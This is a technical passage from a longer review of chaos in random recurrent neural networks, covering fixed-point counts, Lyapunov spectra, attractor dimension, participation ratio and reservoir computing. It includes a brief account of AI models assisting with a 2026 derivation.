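Wainrib and Touboul called c the "topological complexity" and noticed that the largest Lyapunov exponent, like c, grows as the square of g − 1 near the transition and as ln g when g is large. They proposed that the fixed points cause the chaos because the state wanders from saddle to saddle, and tiny differences determine the direction in which it leaves each one. To test the idea in a simpler system, they simulated a particle moving in a plane among randomly placed hills, and found that its average Lyapunov exponent rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of fixed points. The analogy is weak, since a particle confined to a small part of a plane keeps running into hills, while a space with hundreds of dimensions leaves far more room to go around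 them.

A more exact calculation showed that the two growth rates do not match. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, allowed the slopes to vary with position and found that c is about (2/3)⁴(g − 1)³ near the transition. At g = 1.1, the number of fixed points grows e-fold with about every 120 additional units under the older formula, and about every 5,000 under the new one. Wainrib and Touboul had treated the variation of the Jacobian within the ball as negligible, but N multiplies any error in the exponent. At large g, c also differs from the Lyapunov exponent, levelling off at about 0.26 while the exponent keeps growing.

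Stubenrauch and colleagues also found networks that have exponentially many fixed points but are not chaotic. Each unit in these networks receives a sufficiently strong input that is constant in time and varies randomly from unit to unit. Many fixed points are therefore not enough to cause chaos.

A few networks with enormous numbers of fixed points can dominate an ensemble average, so the average can also misrepresent a particular network. Yang, La Camera and Mongillo (2025), in *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks*, calculated both the average and the typical number for a simplified model of a local cortical circuit. The model has rectified linear units and a strong constant excitatory input that balances mostly inhibitory connections. Chaos and exponentially many fixed points appear at the same level of variability in the weights. Above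 that level, the average exceeds the typical number by a factor that grows exponentially with N, though the two growth rates differ only slightly over the range studied. All the fixed points are saddles. When the standard deviation of the weights, before scaling by network size, is 2.5, fewer than 4% of the directions at a typical fixed point are unstable, which could still be dozens of directions in a network of 1,000 units.

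Kac–Rice counts of fixed points in random neural networks are rare. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025), a thesis, cites only two earlier ones and adds one that sorts the fixed points by their number of unstable directions.

### Separate shells

The Kac–Rice formula also gives the density of fixed points at each position, and Stubenrauch and colleagues used this to work out where the fixed points lie. In a large network, nearly all of them are at about the same distance from the silent state, in a thin spherical shell. The activity lies in another shell, whose radius is set by the variance from mean-field theory. The shell of fixed points is the inner one at every g above the transition, and the overlap between the shells disappears as N tends to infinity. Just above the transition, solving their equations to leading order gives a mean squared activation of 2(g − 1)/3 at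 the fixed points, compared with g − 1 for the activity.

The speed of the activity also shows that it stays away from the fixed points. *Kinetic energy in random recurrent neural networks* (Zhang and Huang, 2025) calculates the mean squared speed per unit as (g − 1)³/3 − 5(g − 1)⁴/6 near the transition. For 1,000 units at g = 1.1, this makes q about 0.125. Sussillo and Barak's limit of 10⁻⁴ for 100 units corresponds to 10⁻³ for 1,000 units at the same speed per unit. The typical q is therefore more than a hundred times this limit, even at a coupling strength where the activity is very slow.

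Fixed points can still influence activity in a different shell, because one can lie almost directly beneath it. Stubenrauch and colleagues tested this in a 100-unit network at g = 5. They collected as many fixed points as they could and used the Jacobian of the one nearest the activity at each moment to predict the network's velocity. The correlation between predicted and actual velocity was about 0.5. Moving a reference point straight towards or away from the silent state made such predictions only slightly worse, but rotating it to one side quickly ruined them. Most of the error therefore comes from the difference in direction between the activity and the nearest fixed point, rather than from the gap between the shells. The activity also passed closer to fixed points than random states with matching statistics, so the fixed points seem to attract it to some extent.

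An unstable fixed point can attract the network's state because its stable directions greatly outnumber its unstable ones. A random displacement lies mostly along the stable directions, so the state moves towards the fixed point at first and leaves only once the unstable components have grown. The predictions were therefore better on the approach than on the departure. The attraction also depends on the velocity at the point being zero. Even a small nonzero velocity there considerably weakens the attraction at the distance where the activity usually passes, so slow points may not influence the activity in the same way.

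Fournier, Pacco and colleagues (2025), in *Non-reciprocal interactions and high-dimensional chaos*, are more sceptical of fixed points as a guide to chaos. They studied a model with quadratic random forces, in which they could calculate both the chaotic activity and the distribution of fixed points. Another term, of adjustable strength, favours states with a non-zero mean. With the other parameters set to g = 1 and γ = 0.5, they calculate that exponentially many fixed points with a non-zero mean appear at a strength of about 1.5. The activity acquires a non-zero mean only at about 1.7, so the fixed points alone would give the wrong location for this transition. They do correctly predict the end of chaos at about 4.4, where one of the fixed points becomes stable. Fournier and colleagues conclude that the properties of the chaotic activity cannot be inferred from those of the fixed points.

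The two results are compatible, although Zhang and Huang describe the role of unstable fixed points in chaos as a current debate. Fournier and colleagues compared the activity with whole populations of fixed points, while Stubenrauch and colleagues asked what the nearest fixed point predicts, and that point need not be typical. The cortical model suggests how both results can be true. Yang and colleagues found that its activity lies inside the region that contains the fixed points, but outside the part that contains the typical ones. Exponentially many fixed points lie at the same distance from the origin as the activity, but the typical ones vastly outnumber them.

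### Symmetry and settling

A network is more likely to settle at a fixed point when its weights are symmetric. *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks* varies τ, the correlation between the weight from one unit to another and the weight in the opposite direction. At τ = 1 the weights are fully symmetric, and the network has an energy function, a quantity that falls along every trajectory until the state stops changing. Of 3,000 networks with 700 units each and no symmetry, 740 settled. With fully symmetric weights, 2,960 of 3,000 settled. The simulations held g(1 + τ) at 1.2, so the silent state was equally unstable in both cases.

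The article describes the time limit only as "the allotted time", which makes the failures to settle hard to interpret. The 40 symmetric networks that did not settle were probably still slowing down. The 2,260 asymmetric networks that did not settle may include slow networks as well as chaotic ones.

The 740 asymmetric networks that settled may be consistent with the theory that every fixed point of a large chaotic network is unstable, because g = 1.2 is close to the transition. When extended to this value, the leading-order formulas give fewer than ten unstable directions for a typical fixed point of a 700-unit network, so chance variation could leave some fixed points with none.

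In very large networks, partial symmetry may not be enough to prevent chaos. *Chaos in high-dimensional dynamical systems with tunable non-reciprocity* (2026) finds that its model reaches a chaotic attractor whenever the interactions are at all non-reciprocal. Symmetric systems of this kind can also take a very long time to settle, because their energy function is rough and their motion slows over time. The proportion of networks that settle in a simulation therefore depends on their size and how long the simulation runs.

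Changing the symmetry also tests whether more fixed points mean more chaos. In simulations of 2,000 units, the largest Lyapunov exponent rose as τ fell to about −0.7, and so did the estimated number of fixed points. Below −0.7, the exponent dropped sharply while the estimate kept rising. The activations had become so large that tanh was nearly flat for many units, which damped small perturbations. The estimate uses Wainrib and Touboul's approximation, so its numerical values are doubtful.

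### What a search for fixed points returns

An exhaustive search for fixed points is practical only for small networks. Yang and colleagues could do one for up to about 200 units. For networks of 100 units, Stubenrauch and colleagues started their search from between 1.5 and 10 billion states, and at high g they were still finding new fixed points when they stopped. Larger networks are impractical to search because the number of fixed points grows so quickly with network size. At very large g, the limiting value of c implies an average of roughly 3 × 10¹¹ fixed points for 100 units and 10¹¹⁵ for 1,000.

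Sussillo and Barak's 600 starting states may be plenty for a trained network whose activity stays near a few fixed points, but in a strongly chaotic network they would find only a tiny, biased sample of the fixed points. Stubenrauch and colleagues found that their algorithm reached fixed points close to the origin more often than others, especially when the search was far from complete. This bias affects their own test of landmarks, which relied on an incomplete search of a network at g = 5. A fuller list might contain fixed points closer to the activity, so the true correlation could be higher than 0.5.

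Finding a fixed point in a chaotic network is not evidence that the point matters to the computation. A researcher has to show this separately, for example by checking whether the Jacobian at the fixed point predicts the nearby motion better than the Jacobian at a comparable control point. Sussillo and Barak's patchwork of linear systems was a test of this kind because it could have failed to reproduce the network's response.

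Fixed points that pass such a test might support a symbolic description of the activity. Stubenrauch and colleagues suggest labelling each stretch of a trajectory with the fixed point it passes, which would turn a curve in 100 dimensions into a sequence of symbols. They illustrate the idea with a sketch. But the number of symbols grows exponentially with N, so a run of practical length would pass only a tiny fraction of the fixed points and might rarely return to any of them. The sequence would then contain too few repetitions for anyone to learn which fixed point tends to follow which.

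## Lyapunov exponents, entropy rate and the dimension of an attractor

Listing the fixed points of a large chaotic network is impractical, but one can measure stability along the path its activity takes, because the Jacobian exists at every state, not just near fixed points. The Lyapunov spectrum gives the average exponential rates at which small displacements grow or shrink over a long run. There are N rates, one for each dimension of the state space. Mean-field theory gave the largest of these rates for the 1988 network. With the full spectrum, one can also estimate how many dimensions the long-run activity fills and how quickly observing it reveals details of its starting state.

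### From Jacobians to exponents

Divide time into short steps of length δ, and let M(n) be the matrix that advances a very small displacement from step n to step n + 1. For the rate network, M(n) is approximately the identity plus δ times the Jacobian. Over m steps, the product M(m)···M(2)M(1) turns a tiny ball of starting states into an ellipsoid. The singular values σᵢ of this product are the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes, in units of the ball's radius, and the Lyapunov exponents are their long-run growth rates:

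λᵢ = lim ln σᵢ(m) / (mδ) as m → ∞

By Oseledets's theorem, these limits exist under mild conditions and are the same for typical trajectories on one attractor. At a fixed point, M(n) is constant, and for small δ the exponents are the real parts of the Jacobian's eigenvalues.

Multiplying the matrices directly fails on a computer. If the largest exponent is 0.30 and the smallest is −0.60, after 50 time constants the longest axis is e⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, times the shortest, and ordinary floating-point numbers have only about 16 digits. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, give the standard algorithm, which avoids this problem:

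1. Run the network until it reaches its attractor, and choose k perpendicular displacements of length 1.
2. Advance the network, and multiply the displacements by M(n) at every step.
3. Before the displacements become nearly parallel, write the matrix that contains them as a product QR. The columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R has only zeros below its diagonal.
4. Add the logarithms of R's diagonal entries to running totals, and continue from the columns of Q. At the end, divide the totals by the elapsed time.

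Suppose that two displacements have become (2, 0) and (3, 0.5). The second points mostly along the first. The QR step removes that part and leaves a length of 0.5, so the diagonal of R contains 2 and 0.5, with logarithms 0.69 and −0.69. The product of these two entries is the area of the parallelogram that the displacements span. More generally, the product of the first k diagonal entries is a k-dimensional volume, and the sum of the first k exponents is the growth rate of such volumes. This is how the algorithm recovers the smaller exponents, even though almost any single displacement would eventually grow at the largest rate.

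The averaging requires a long simulation. Clark discards at least 300 time constants of activity, lets the displacements align for another 200, and then averages over 2,000 to 8,000 time constants, usually with a QR step every half time constant.

### Two numbers from the spectrum

Suppose a system with five variables, updated in discrete steps, has the exponents 0.30, 0.10, −0.05, −0.25 and −0.60. (A continuous-time network without changing input would also have an exponent of zero unless it sat at a fixed point, because a displacement along its own path neither grows nor shrinks on average.)

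The entropy rate measures how fast the dynamics reveal information about the starting state. Suppose an observer divides the state space into cells and records only which cell the state is in over time. Two states that start in the same cell look identical at first, but chaos separates them until they visit different cells, so the record distinguishes more and more starting states. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy rate is the rate at which this record gains information, for the most informative choice of cells. It is at most the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, and equals that sum under suitable conditions, by Pesin's formula. In the example, the sum is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 natural units of information per unit of time, or about 0.58 bits.

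The attractor dimension depends on the negative exponents too. Adding the exponents one at a time gives 0.30, 0.40, 0.35, 0.10 and −0.50, so four-dimensional volumes still grow slightly while five-dimensional ones shrink. The Kaplan–Yorke formula interpolates between the two. If j is the largest number of exponents whose sum is not negative, then

D = j + (λ₁ + … + λⱼ) / |λⱼ₊₁|

which here is 4 + 0.10/0.60, or about 4.17. Only two directions are unstable, yet the attractor has more than four dimensions, because growth along those two compensates for slow shrinkage along two others. Kaplan and Yorke conjectured that D equals the information dimension, which describes how the attractor fills the state space at ever finer resolution. Mathematicians have proved this only in special cases. Estimating a dimension directly from sampled states takes an amount of data that grows exponentially with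 the dimension, so for a large network the spectrum is the practical route.

### Extensive chaos

Engelken and colleagues numerically computed the full Lyapunov spectrum of the 1988 network. When they plotted the exponents against rank divided by network size N, the curves for different sizes coincided. The entropy rate and the attractor dimension therefore grow in proportion to N, which is called extensive chaos. Sompolinsky and colleagues had predicted extensive chaos in this network, and physicists expect it in systems such as a large body of turbulent fluid, where doubling the volume roughly adds a second independent copy. A random network in which every unit connects to every other doesn't divide into such parts, and some globally coupled systems are not extensive.

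In a network without self-connections, the average exponent is −1 in units of the inverse time constant, whatever the coupling strength g. Each unit's leak contributes −1 to the diagonal of the Jacobian, which has no other terms, so the exponents sum to −N. Raising g can only redistribute growth and shrinkage among the directions. In a large network the spectrum is also symmetric around −1, so an exponent of 0.2 has a partner near −2.2. Engelken and colleagues trace this to a symmetry of the dynamics. In coordinates that shrink with the leak, reversing time has the same effect as reversing the sign of every weight, and the reversed weights are as likely to be drawn as the originals. Training generally breaks this symmetry.

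The attractor dimension rises from zero at the onset of chaos, peaks at slightly less than 10% of N, and then falls a little as the coupling strength g increases further. The largest Lyapunov exponent keeps growing over the same range. With strong coupling, most units are saturated at any moment and barely respond to changes in their input, so fewer directions are unstable, but those that remain expand faster. "More chaotic" is therefore ambiguous at strong coupling, because the largest exponent grows while the attractor dimension falls.

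The 10% figure applies to continuous-time networks. Engelken and colleagues found that longer time steps greatly increase the number of positive exponents and, with it, the attractor dimension. The discrete-time networks common in machine learning are therefore not just coarse versions of continuous-time ones.

Time-varying input can remove the chaos. Engelken and colleagues gave each unit its own random input and replayed the same input from different starting states. Stronger input pushed all the exponents towards −1, partly by driving more units into saturation and partly by making successive Jacobians less alike. The entropy rate and the attractor dimension fell, and with strong enough input, trajectories from almost all starting states converged. The attractor dimension for a given input was then zero, although the activity still varied with the input and could look high-dimensional.

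### A theory of the whole spectrum

In 1988 Sompolinsky and colleagues left open how to calculate the full Lyapunov spectrum. Clark solved this problem in October 2026, apart from one unproved assumption. His theory gives the fraction of exponents below any threshold s, which is enough to reconstruct the spectrum.

Clark first turns the problem of counting exponents into one of measuring a response. Multiplying every M(n) by e^(−δs) lowers each exponent by s, so exactly the directions whose exponents were below s now decay. He then kicks the displacement at one moment and looks for the response that dies away in both the distant past and the distant future. With one variable, if the displacement halves at every step, a kick of size 1 produces the values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, with zero before the kick. If the displacement doubles at every step, the only such response comes before the kick.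 It grows through −1/4 to −1/2, and the kick then cancels it, since 2 × (−1/2) + 1 = 0. Just after the kick, the response is therefore 1 in the decaying case and 0 in the growing case.

With N variables, a matrix converts the kick into the response immediately afterward. This matrix keeps the decaying part of the kick and removes the growing part, so its trace is the number of decaying directions. For the five exponents above and s = 0, the trace is 3. The result is exact for any finite network.

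To apply mean-field methods, Clark then describes the response as the solution of a least-squares problem with a small penalty, η², on the response's size. This problem is equivalent to two coupled equations, one running forwards in time and the other backwards.

Finally, Clark applies the cavity method to these equations. In the original mean-field derivation, the feedback that a unit received from its own output cancelled. But the backward equation sends signals through the connections in reverse, so a signal can leave and return through the same weight. These contributions add up because the square of a weight is never negative, so he has to keep them. This gives a single-unit problem in which the slope of the unit's φ varies over time, with statistics that mean-field theory already provides, and two feedback functions must be consistent with the unit's average response.

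The theory recovers the known spectrum of the silent state and the known formula for the largest exponent. It also closely matches the spectra of simulated networks of 4,096 units at g = 3 and g = 5. The exact result holds when η goes to zero in a network of fixed size, while the cavity method takes N to infinity first. Clark assumes that the order of these limits makes no difference, as physicists routinely do for random matrices, and leaves the proof to mathematicians. The support for this step therefore comes from the simulations.

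Clark reports that the AI model GPT-6 Astra produced the initial derivation of the full spectrum, a problem he had assumed was intractable. He asked for it in a session where the model had already derived other results about random networks, and the model worked on its own for 100 minutes. Its derivation relied on a theorem about determinants of infinite operators, and Clark found it "complicated and somewhat mysterious". He arrived at the clearer version described above while working with GPT-6 Astra and a second model, Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote the code for both the theory and the simulations, so a separate check would be valuable.

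In *Full Lyapunov Spectra of Random Neural Networks, Part I*, Wang and Dai (2026) used another model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, to help derive a theory that overlaps with Clark's. They learned of Clark's work only near the end. Their predictions for the share of exponents above each threshold differ from simulations by less than 0.018, and they fixed the prediction for g = 2.5 before running the simulations that tested it. An error of that size could still matter for the positive exponents, which make up less than a tenth of the spectrum. Wang and Dai later refined the calculation and came within 3% of the simulated attractor dimension and sum of positive exponents, but they already knew those values. They also did not prove that the limits can be exchanged.

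Wang and Dai also tested whether the Jacobians at single moments determine the spectrum. At g = 1.3, they replayed the slopes of the units at different speeds while leaving the leak unchanged. This changes neither the distribution of Jacobians at any one moment nor the average exponent of −1. Yet in networks of 4,096 units, tripling the speed reduced the number of positive exponents from 10 to 2.5 on average. Instability therefore depends on how long the Jacobian keeps stretching the same directions. The silent state is an extreme case because its Jacobian never changes. By the circular law, it has about 260 unstable directions at this size and coupling strength, compared with the 10 positive exponents at normal speed.

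### Attractor dimension and participation ratio

Neuroscientists more often measure dimension with the participation ratio. *Dimension of Activity in Random Neural Networks* (Clark, Abbott and Litwin-Kumar, 2023) calculates it for the 1988 network by adding two units at once, which gives the covariance between them. The participation ratio also grows in proportion to N. As g becomes very large, it approaches 6.02% of N for the activations x and 12.6% of N for the firing rates φ(x).

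Just above the transition, both values are close to N(g − 1)³/4.27. For 100,000 units at g = 1.1, this gives about 23 dimensions, while the silent state has roughly 1,600 unstable directions. Most of these unstable directions therefore contribute little to the network's eventual activity. For 1,000 units the formula gives 0.23, but a participation ratio is never below 1, so at this coupling strength the formula applies only to much larger networks.

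The values for activations and rates differ at strong coupling because the participation ratio depends on the choice of variables. For example, two independent variables with variance 1 have a participation ratio of 2. Recording the first in units a tenth as large raises its variance to 100 and lowers the ratio to 101²/10,001, or about 1.02. The Lyapunov exponents don't change, because multiplying a displacement by ten only adds ln 10 to its logarithm, and this constant divided by the elapsed time approaches zero as the time grows. The same argument applies to any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse, since it stretches or shrinks displacements on the attractor by a bounded factor. Tanh is such a change, so x and φ(x) have the same Lyapunov exponents and the same attractor dimension.

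The participation ratio can exceed the attractor dimension, as it does for a winding limit cycle, and can be lower if some directions have little variance. Engelken and colleagues add that it uses only pairwise covariances and can miss structure that involves several units at once. But an experimenter can calculate the participation ratio from recorded activity alone, whereas the QR algorithm needs the Jacobian and therefore a model of the network.

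Both measures give a small fraction of N, so chaotic activity is low-dimensional relative to the state space. But a tenth of N is 100 dimensions for a network of 1,000 units and 10,000 for a network of 100,000. A low-dimensional explanation needs few enough variables for a person to follow, and their number should not grow with the size of the network. The chaotic random network fails this requirement at any fixed g above 1. Knowing that an attractor has 80 dimensions also does not provide 80 variables that describe it, because the attractor may curve through many more linear dimensions and its shape depends on the particular weights.

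A low participation ratio in a recording is also weak evidence for a low-dimensional computation. The theory of Clark and colleagues implies that 200 units sampled from a network of 100,000 would have a participation ratio of about 197 at very strong coupling, close to the maximum of 200. At g = 1.1, a sample of the same size would have a participation ratio of only about 21, even though the network has random weights and performs no task.

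### Spectra before and after training

Training can collapse a high-dimensional attractor. Engelken and colleagues used FORCE, which adjusts the output weights while the output feeds back into the network, to train a chaotic network of 200 units with g = 1.5 to produce a sine wave. The largest Lyapunov exponent became zero and the others negative, so the entropy rate fell to zero and the attractor dimension to one. These exponents are those of a stable limit cycle, and they were computed without searching for fixed points.

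They also compared three training methods on a harder task, in which a 500-unit network had to respond to an input pulse with an oscillation of changing frequency. The methods were FORCE, full-FORCE (which adjusts all the recurrent weights to imitate a teacher network) and backpropagation through time, the standard gradient method. The largest exponent was most negative with full-FORCE, so its solution was the most stable against very small disturbances. One task is not enough to rank the methods, and exponents do not predict the effect of larger disturbances, which can push a network towards a different attractor.

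A network can be barely chaotic and still have a high-dimensional attractor. Engelken and colleagues showed this with long short-term memory networks, whose units have gates that control how long they retain information. Adjusting the forget gates to retain more lowered the largest exponent and the entropy rate but raised the attractor dimension. The dimension rose because many exponents had moved close to zero, and it takes many slightly negative exponents to cancel even a small positive sum.

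Exponents near zero also make networks easier to train. Backpropagation through time computes how an early change in the state affects a later error by multiplying the same Jacobians that define the Lyapunov spectrum. If the largest exponent is 0.05 per step, the gradient can grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over 200 steps. If it is −0.05, the gradient shrinks by the same factor, and the network can hardly learn from events 200 steps earlier.

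For some tasks, gradient growth is unavoidable. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) proved in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* that, for all popular recurrent architectures, gradients diverge if the network's states converge to a chaotic attractor. In their experiments, gradients exploded during training on data from the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable example of chaos. A better architecture cannot remove the problem because, as *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) points out, a network that reproduces a chaotic system must itself be chaotic. Its long-range gradients therefore become less usable as it gets closer to the right behaviour.

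When the target isn't chaotic, one can adjust the exponents directly. In *Gradient Flossing*, Engelken (2023) computes the leading exponents with the QR algorithm during training and changes the weights to push them towards zero, which helps networks learn dependencies between distant events. This method would be wrong for reconstructing the Lorenz system, because the correct network has a positive exponent, so the best spectrum depends on the task.

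Other researchers use the spectrum to monitor or predict training. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt et al., 2020) computed it for networks receiving ordinary sequence data and found it to be a robust indicator of training stability across different settings. *Hyperpruning* (2025) uses it to search among pruned networks, which have some of their connections removed. A second network compresses each spectrum into a few numbers, which arrange the pruned variants by their accuracy after training. This helps in choosing a variant, but a correlation with accuracy doesn't explain how the accurate networks solve the task. More recently, researchers have applied Lyapunov analysis to models that reason by repeatedly updating a hidden state.

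### What a spectrum leaves out

The Lyapunov spectrum does not identify the computation that a network performs. Reversing the sign of the output weights in a network trained to choose between two options makes every answer wrong, but it leaves the recurrent dynamics and all the exponents unchanged unless the output feeds back into the network. Networks trained on the same task can also have different spectra, as in the comparison of training methods.

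The Lyapunov exponents are the same in all coordinates, which makes them more reliable than the participation ratio, but it also means they contain no information about which units carry a variable or what that variable represents. Two stable limit cycles, for example, have the same attractor dimension and entropy rate even if they produce different rhythms. The exponents are also averages over a long run, so a brief period of instability in which a network makes a decision may barely affect them.

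Researchers can recover some of this detail by computing growth rates over short intervals, along with the directions in which displacements grow. For random networks, Engelken and colleagues examined the direction in which displacements grow fastest on average. This direction involves about a third of the network at any moment, as measured by a participation ratio over units, and the units that contribute most change over time. Researchers therefore cannot trace the instability to a small, fixed group of units and study that group separately.

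## Reservoir computing: reading answers from transient activity

A random recurrent network can perform useful computations even if nobody trains its internal connections. In reservoir computing, an input signal drives a fixed random network, the reservoir, and a training algorithm sets only the weights that combine the units' activity into an output. The network can produce an answer while its activity is still changing, without first reaching a fixed point.

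Two groups developed the method independently. Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, introduced the echo state network, whose units take continuous values and update in discrete steps. In 2002 Maass, Natschläger and Markram introduced the liquid state machine, which uses spiking neurons and was meant as a model of brain circuits. In its simplest form, an echo state network follows

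x(n+1) = tanh(Wx(n) + W_in u(n+1)), with output y(n) = W_out x(n)

The random matrices W and W_in stay fixed. To find W_out, one drives the network with a training input, discards the first part of the run, and collects the remaining states as the columns of a matrix X and the desired outputs as the columns of Y. Ridge regression then minimises the squared error plus a penalty, β times the sum of the squared output weights. The solution takes one calculation:

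W_out = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + βI)⁻¹

The penalty matters when units carry similar signals. Suppose the target has size 1 and two units' signals differ by only a thousandth of it. Ordinary regression can recover the target with weights of 1,000 and −1,000, but independent noise of size 0.01 in each unit would add noise of about 14 to the output. Ridge regression keeps the weights smaller but fits the target slightly less closely.

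In his introductory example, Jaeger trained a network of 100 units to turn the input sin(n/5) into half its seventh power. He connected 5% of the pairs of units at random, ran the network for 300 steps and used ordinary regression to fit the output weights to the last 200. The mean squared test error was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. A linear network could not do this, because it responds to a sine wave only at the same frequency, while sin⁷ also contains three, five and seven times that frequency. The tanh units generate these extra frequencies in different proportions, and the readout combines them. The method also worked on harder problems. In *Harnessing nonlinearity* (2004), Jaeger and Haas reported a 2,400-fold improvement in accuracy over earlier techniques on a benchmark for predicting a chaotic time series.

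### The echo state property

A fixed readout is useful only if the reservoir's whole input history determines its current state. Jaeger calls this the echo state property. It requires the influence of the starting state to fade, so two copies of the reservoir that start in different states must converge when they receive the same input.

Two simple tests partly determine whether a network has the property. The first uses the largest singular value of W, which is the most that W can stretch a vector. If it is below 1, the copies move closer at every step, because tanh never increases a difference. The second uses the spectral radius, which is the largest absolute value among W's eigenvalues. If it is above 1, the silent state is unstable, and the network lacks the property for any set of inputs that includes zero. For a large random matrix whose entries have variance g²/N, the largest singular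 value is about 2g and the spectral radius is about g, so the first test guarantees convergence only below g = 1/2, and the second rules it out above g = 1. Jaeger found in practice that the property held almost up to a spectral radius of 1.

Strong input can restore the echo state property when the spectral radius is above 1. Jaeger's example is a single tanh unit with a weight of 2 on its own past output. Without input, it has stable states near 0.96 and −0.96, and the starting state determines which one it reaches. If the input always lies between 3 and 4, the argument of tanh is at least 1, where the slope is at most 0.42. The difference between two copies of the unit receiving the same input then shrinks to at most 2 × 0.42, or 84%, of its size at each step. *A Survey on Reservoir Computing and Its Interdisciplinary Applications* (Zhang and Vargas, 2023) cites a proof that a spectral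 radius below 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for the property, although many researchers treat it as a requirement.

### Memory capacity

The effect of a reservoir's starting state must fade, but its activity must retain information about recent inputs. Memory capacity measures how much it retains. To compute it, researchers feed in a random signal whose values are independent of each other and, for each delay k, train a separate linear readout to reproduce the input from k steps earlier. The capacity is the sum, over all delays, of the squared correlation between the readout's output and the past input. Each squared correlation is between 0 and 1.

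The capacity cannot exceed the number of units, N. Each signal over a long run forms a vector, and the vectors for past inputs at different delays are perpendicular because those inputs are uncorrelated. Every readout combines the signals of the N units, so it lies in a subspace of at most N dimensions. If the input vectors are scaled to length 1, the squared correlation at delay k is the squared length of the delay-k vector's projection onto that subspace. Because the input vectors are perpendicular, these squared lengths add up to at most N. A chain of N linear units, each passing its value to the next, reaches this limit by holding the last N inputs exactly. But the chain could never produce sin⁷, so a large capacity doesn't make a reservoir good at every task.

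For a linear network, the capacity equals the rank of the matrix whose columns W_in, WW_in, W²W_in and so on are the patterns that an input leaves in the network after 0, 1, 2 and more steps. *Memory of Recurrent Networks* points out that many published measurements disagree with this result. Old inputs are hard to recover numerically. With a spectral radius of 0.9, an input's trace after 100 steps is typically about 1/38,000 of its original size, so slight noise or rounding error can hide it even when the rank is N.

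Memory capacity is a property of the whole network. *Tailoring Echo State Networks for Optimal Learning* (2017) finds that it depends on all of W's eigenvalues. We therefore usually cannot identify a single unit, or a single direction in state space, that holds the input from ten steps ago.

### Separating inputs and the edge of chaos

A reservoir has to separate inputs that require different answers, but it should also respond similarly to noisy versions of the same input. These requirements conflict because a strongly contracting network removes noise along with the differences that the readout needs, while a chaotic network amplifies both.

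In 2004 Bertschinger and Natschläger argued that reservoirs work best at the edge of chaos, the boundary between these two regimes, where differences neither vanish quickly nor grow. Toyoizumi and Abbott qualified this in 2011 by calculating how well a readout can reconstruct a weak input. They found that performance falls off more slowly on the chaotic side of the boundary than on the non-chaotic side, so a mildly chaotic network may need less precise tuning than a non-chaotic one.

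According to Zhang and Vargas, Jaeger objects to the term "edge of chaos", arguing that the relevant boundary is where the echo state property fails, which need not be where chaos begins. Without input, his single unit lacks the property because it has two stable states, but it isn't chaotic. Zhang and Vargas also quote the conclusion that scaling the spectral radius toward the edge has "no general benefit". The best setting depends on the task, since a task that requires only recent inputs gains nothing from slow forgetting.

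Input also shifts the edge of chaos. Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky showed in 2010 that a rhythmic input can suppress chaos in a random rate network, and that the input strength required depends on the frequency. Engelken and colleagues found the same effect with random inputs. *Transient Chaotic Dimensionality Expansion by Recurrent Networks* (Keup, Kühn and colleagues, 2021) reports that giving two copies of a rate network identical noise can keep the network non-chaotic at any finite coupling strength, provided the noise grows with the coupling in a particular way. A coupling strength of 1 therefore marks the edge only for a network without input, and a reservoir tuned to that value may be far from the edge when it receives input.

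### Reading a chaotic network early

Chaos can help a readout that acts before noise has spread through the network. Keup and colleagues showed this in networks of binary units, which have states of −1 or 1 and update at random moments, on average once per time constant τ.

Suppose two copies of the network have the same weights and update times but differ in H of their N units. The input to any unit differs between the copies by an amount proportional to √(H/N), because the difference is a sum of H random contributions of size about 1/√N. If the units have a sharp threshold, a unit updates differently only when its input lies within this distance of the threshold. The fraction of units that update differently is therefore also proportional to √(H/N), which is much larger than H/N when H/N is small. In a network of 10,000 such units, changing one unit changes about 64 others within one time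 constant. The difference stops growing while the copies are still partly correlated.

Keup and colleagues turn this difference into an approximate dimension, d = 2H, because two random binary vectors of length d differ in d/2 places on average. The dimension then follows

√d(t) = √d* − (√d* − √d(0)) e^(−t/2τ)

where d* is the final value, at most 81% of N. They apply this formula twice. The signal dimension, d_s, describes how far the network's responses to different patterns spread, and the noise dimension, d_n, describes the spread of its responses to noisy versions of one pattern. What helps the readout is the difference d_s − d_n.

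The difference between the signal dimension d_s and the noise dimension d_n rises and then falls. Suppose the signal starts with a small dimension and the noise with almost none. Then √d_s − √d_n equals √d_s(0) e^(−t/2τ), which shrinks from the start, while √d_s + √d_n grows. Their product, d_s − d_n, peaks when e^(−t/2τ) is about 1/2. The best time to read the network is therefore 2τ ln 2, or about 1.4 updates per unit after the pattern arrives, almost regardless of the coupling strength.

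The main simulation used a network of 500 units with a coupling strength of 0.8. Keup and colleagues set 10 units to one of 50 random patterns, with noise of standard deviation 0.3 added to each entry, and let the network run. At every moment they trained 50 linear readouts, one per pattern, on 100 noisy versions of each pattern and tested them on 20 more. Classification accuracy rose and then declined, as the theory predicts, though the formula overestimated the readout signal. Accuracy stayed above chance because some of the noise was too weak to change any unit's update and died out.

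d_s − d_n grows more in larger networks. In the limit of strong coupling, it peaks at [(1/π)√(2N/d_s(0)) + 1/4] times its initial value. This factor is about 3.4 for 500 units and a 10-dimensional input, and quadrupling the number of units raises it to about 6.6.

The benefit requires noisy versions of one pattern to start closer together than different patterns do. The theory also assumes that both copies update at the same random times, which a brain could not repeat from trial to trial. The expansion in dimension applies to binary networks but not directly to rate networks. In a chaotic rate network with 250 units and g = 5.8, the pattern affected every unit at once, so a noise-free readout was perfect after one step. But the differences between patterns were so small that the readout needed very large weights, and readout noise of only 10⁻⁴ disrupted early classification. With this noise,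 accuracy peaked later, once chaos had amplified the differences. Chaos therefore improves the signal-to-noise ratio in a rate network, and the best time to read depends strongly on the coupling strength. Simulations of one spiking network and one long short-term memory network also showed a temporary peak in accuracy.
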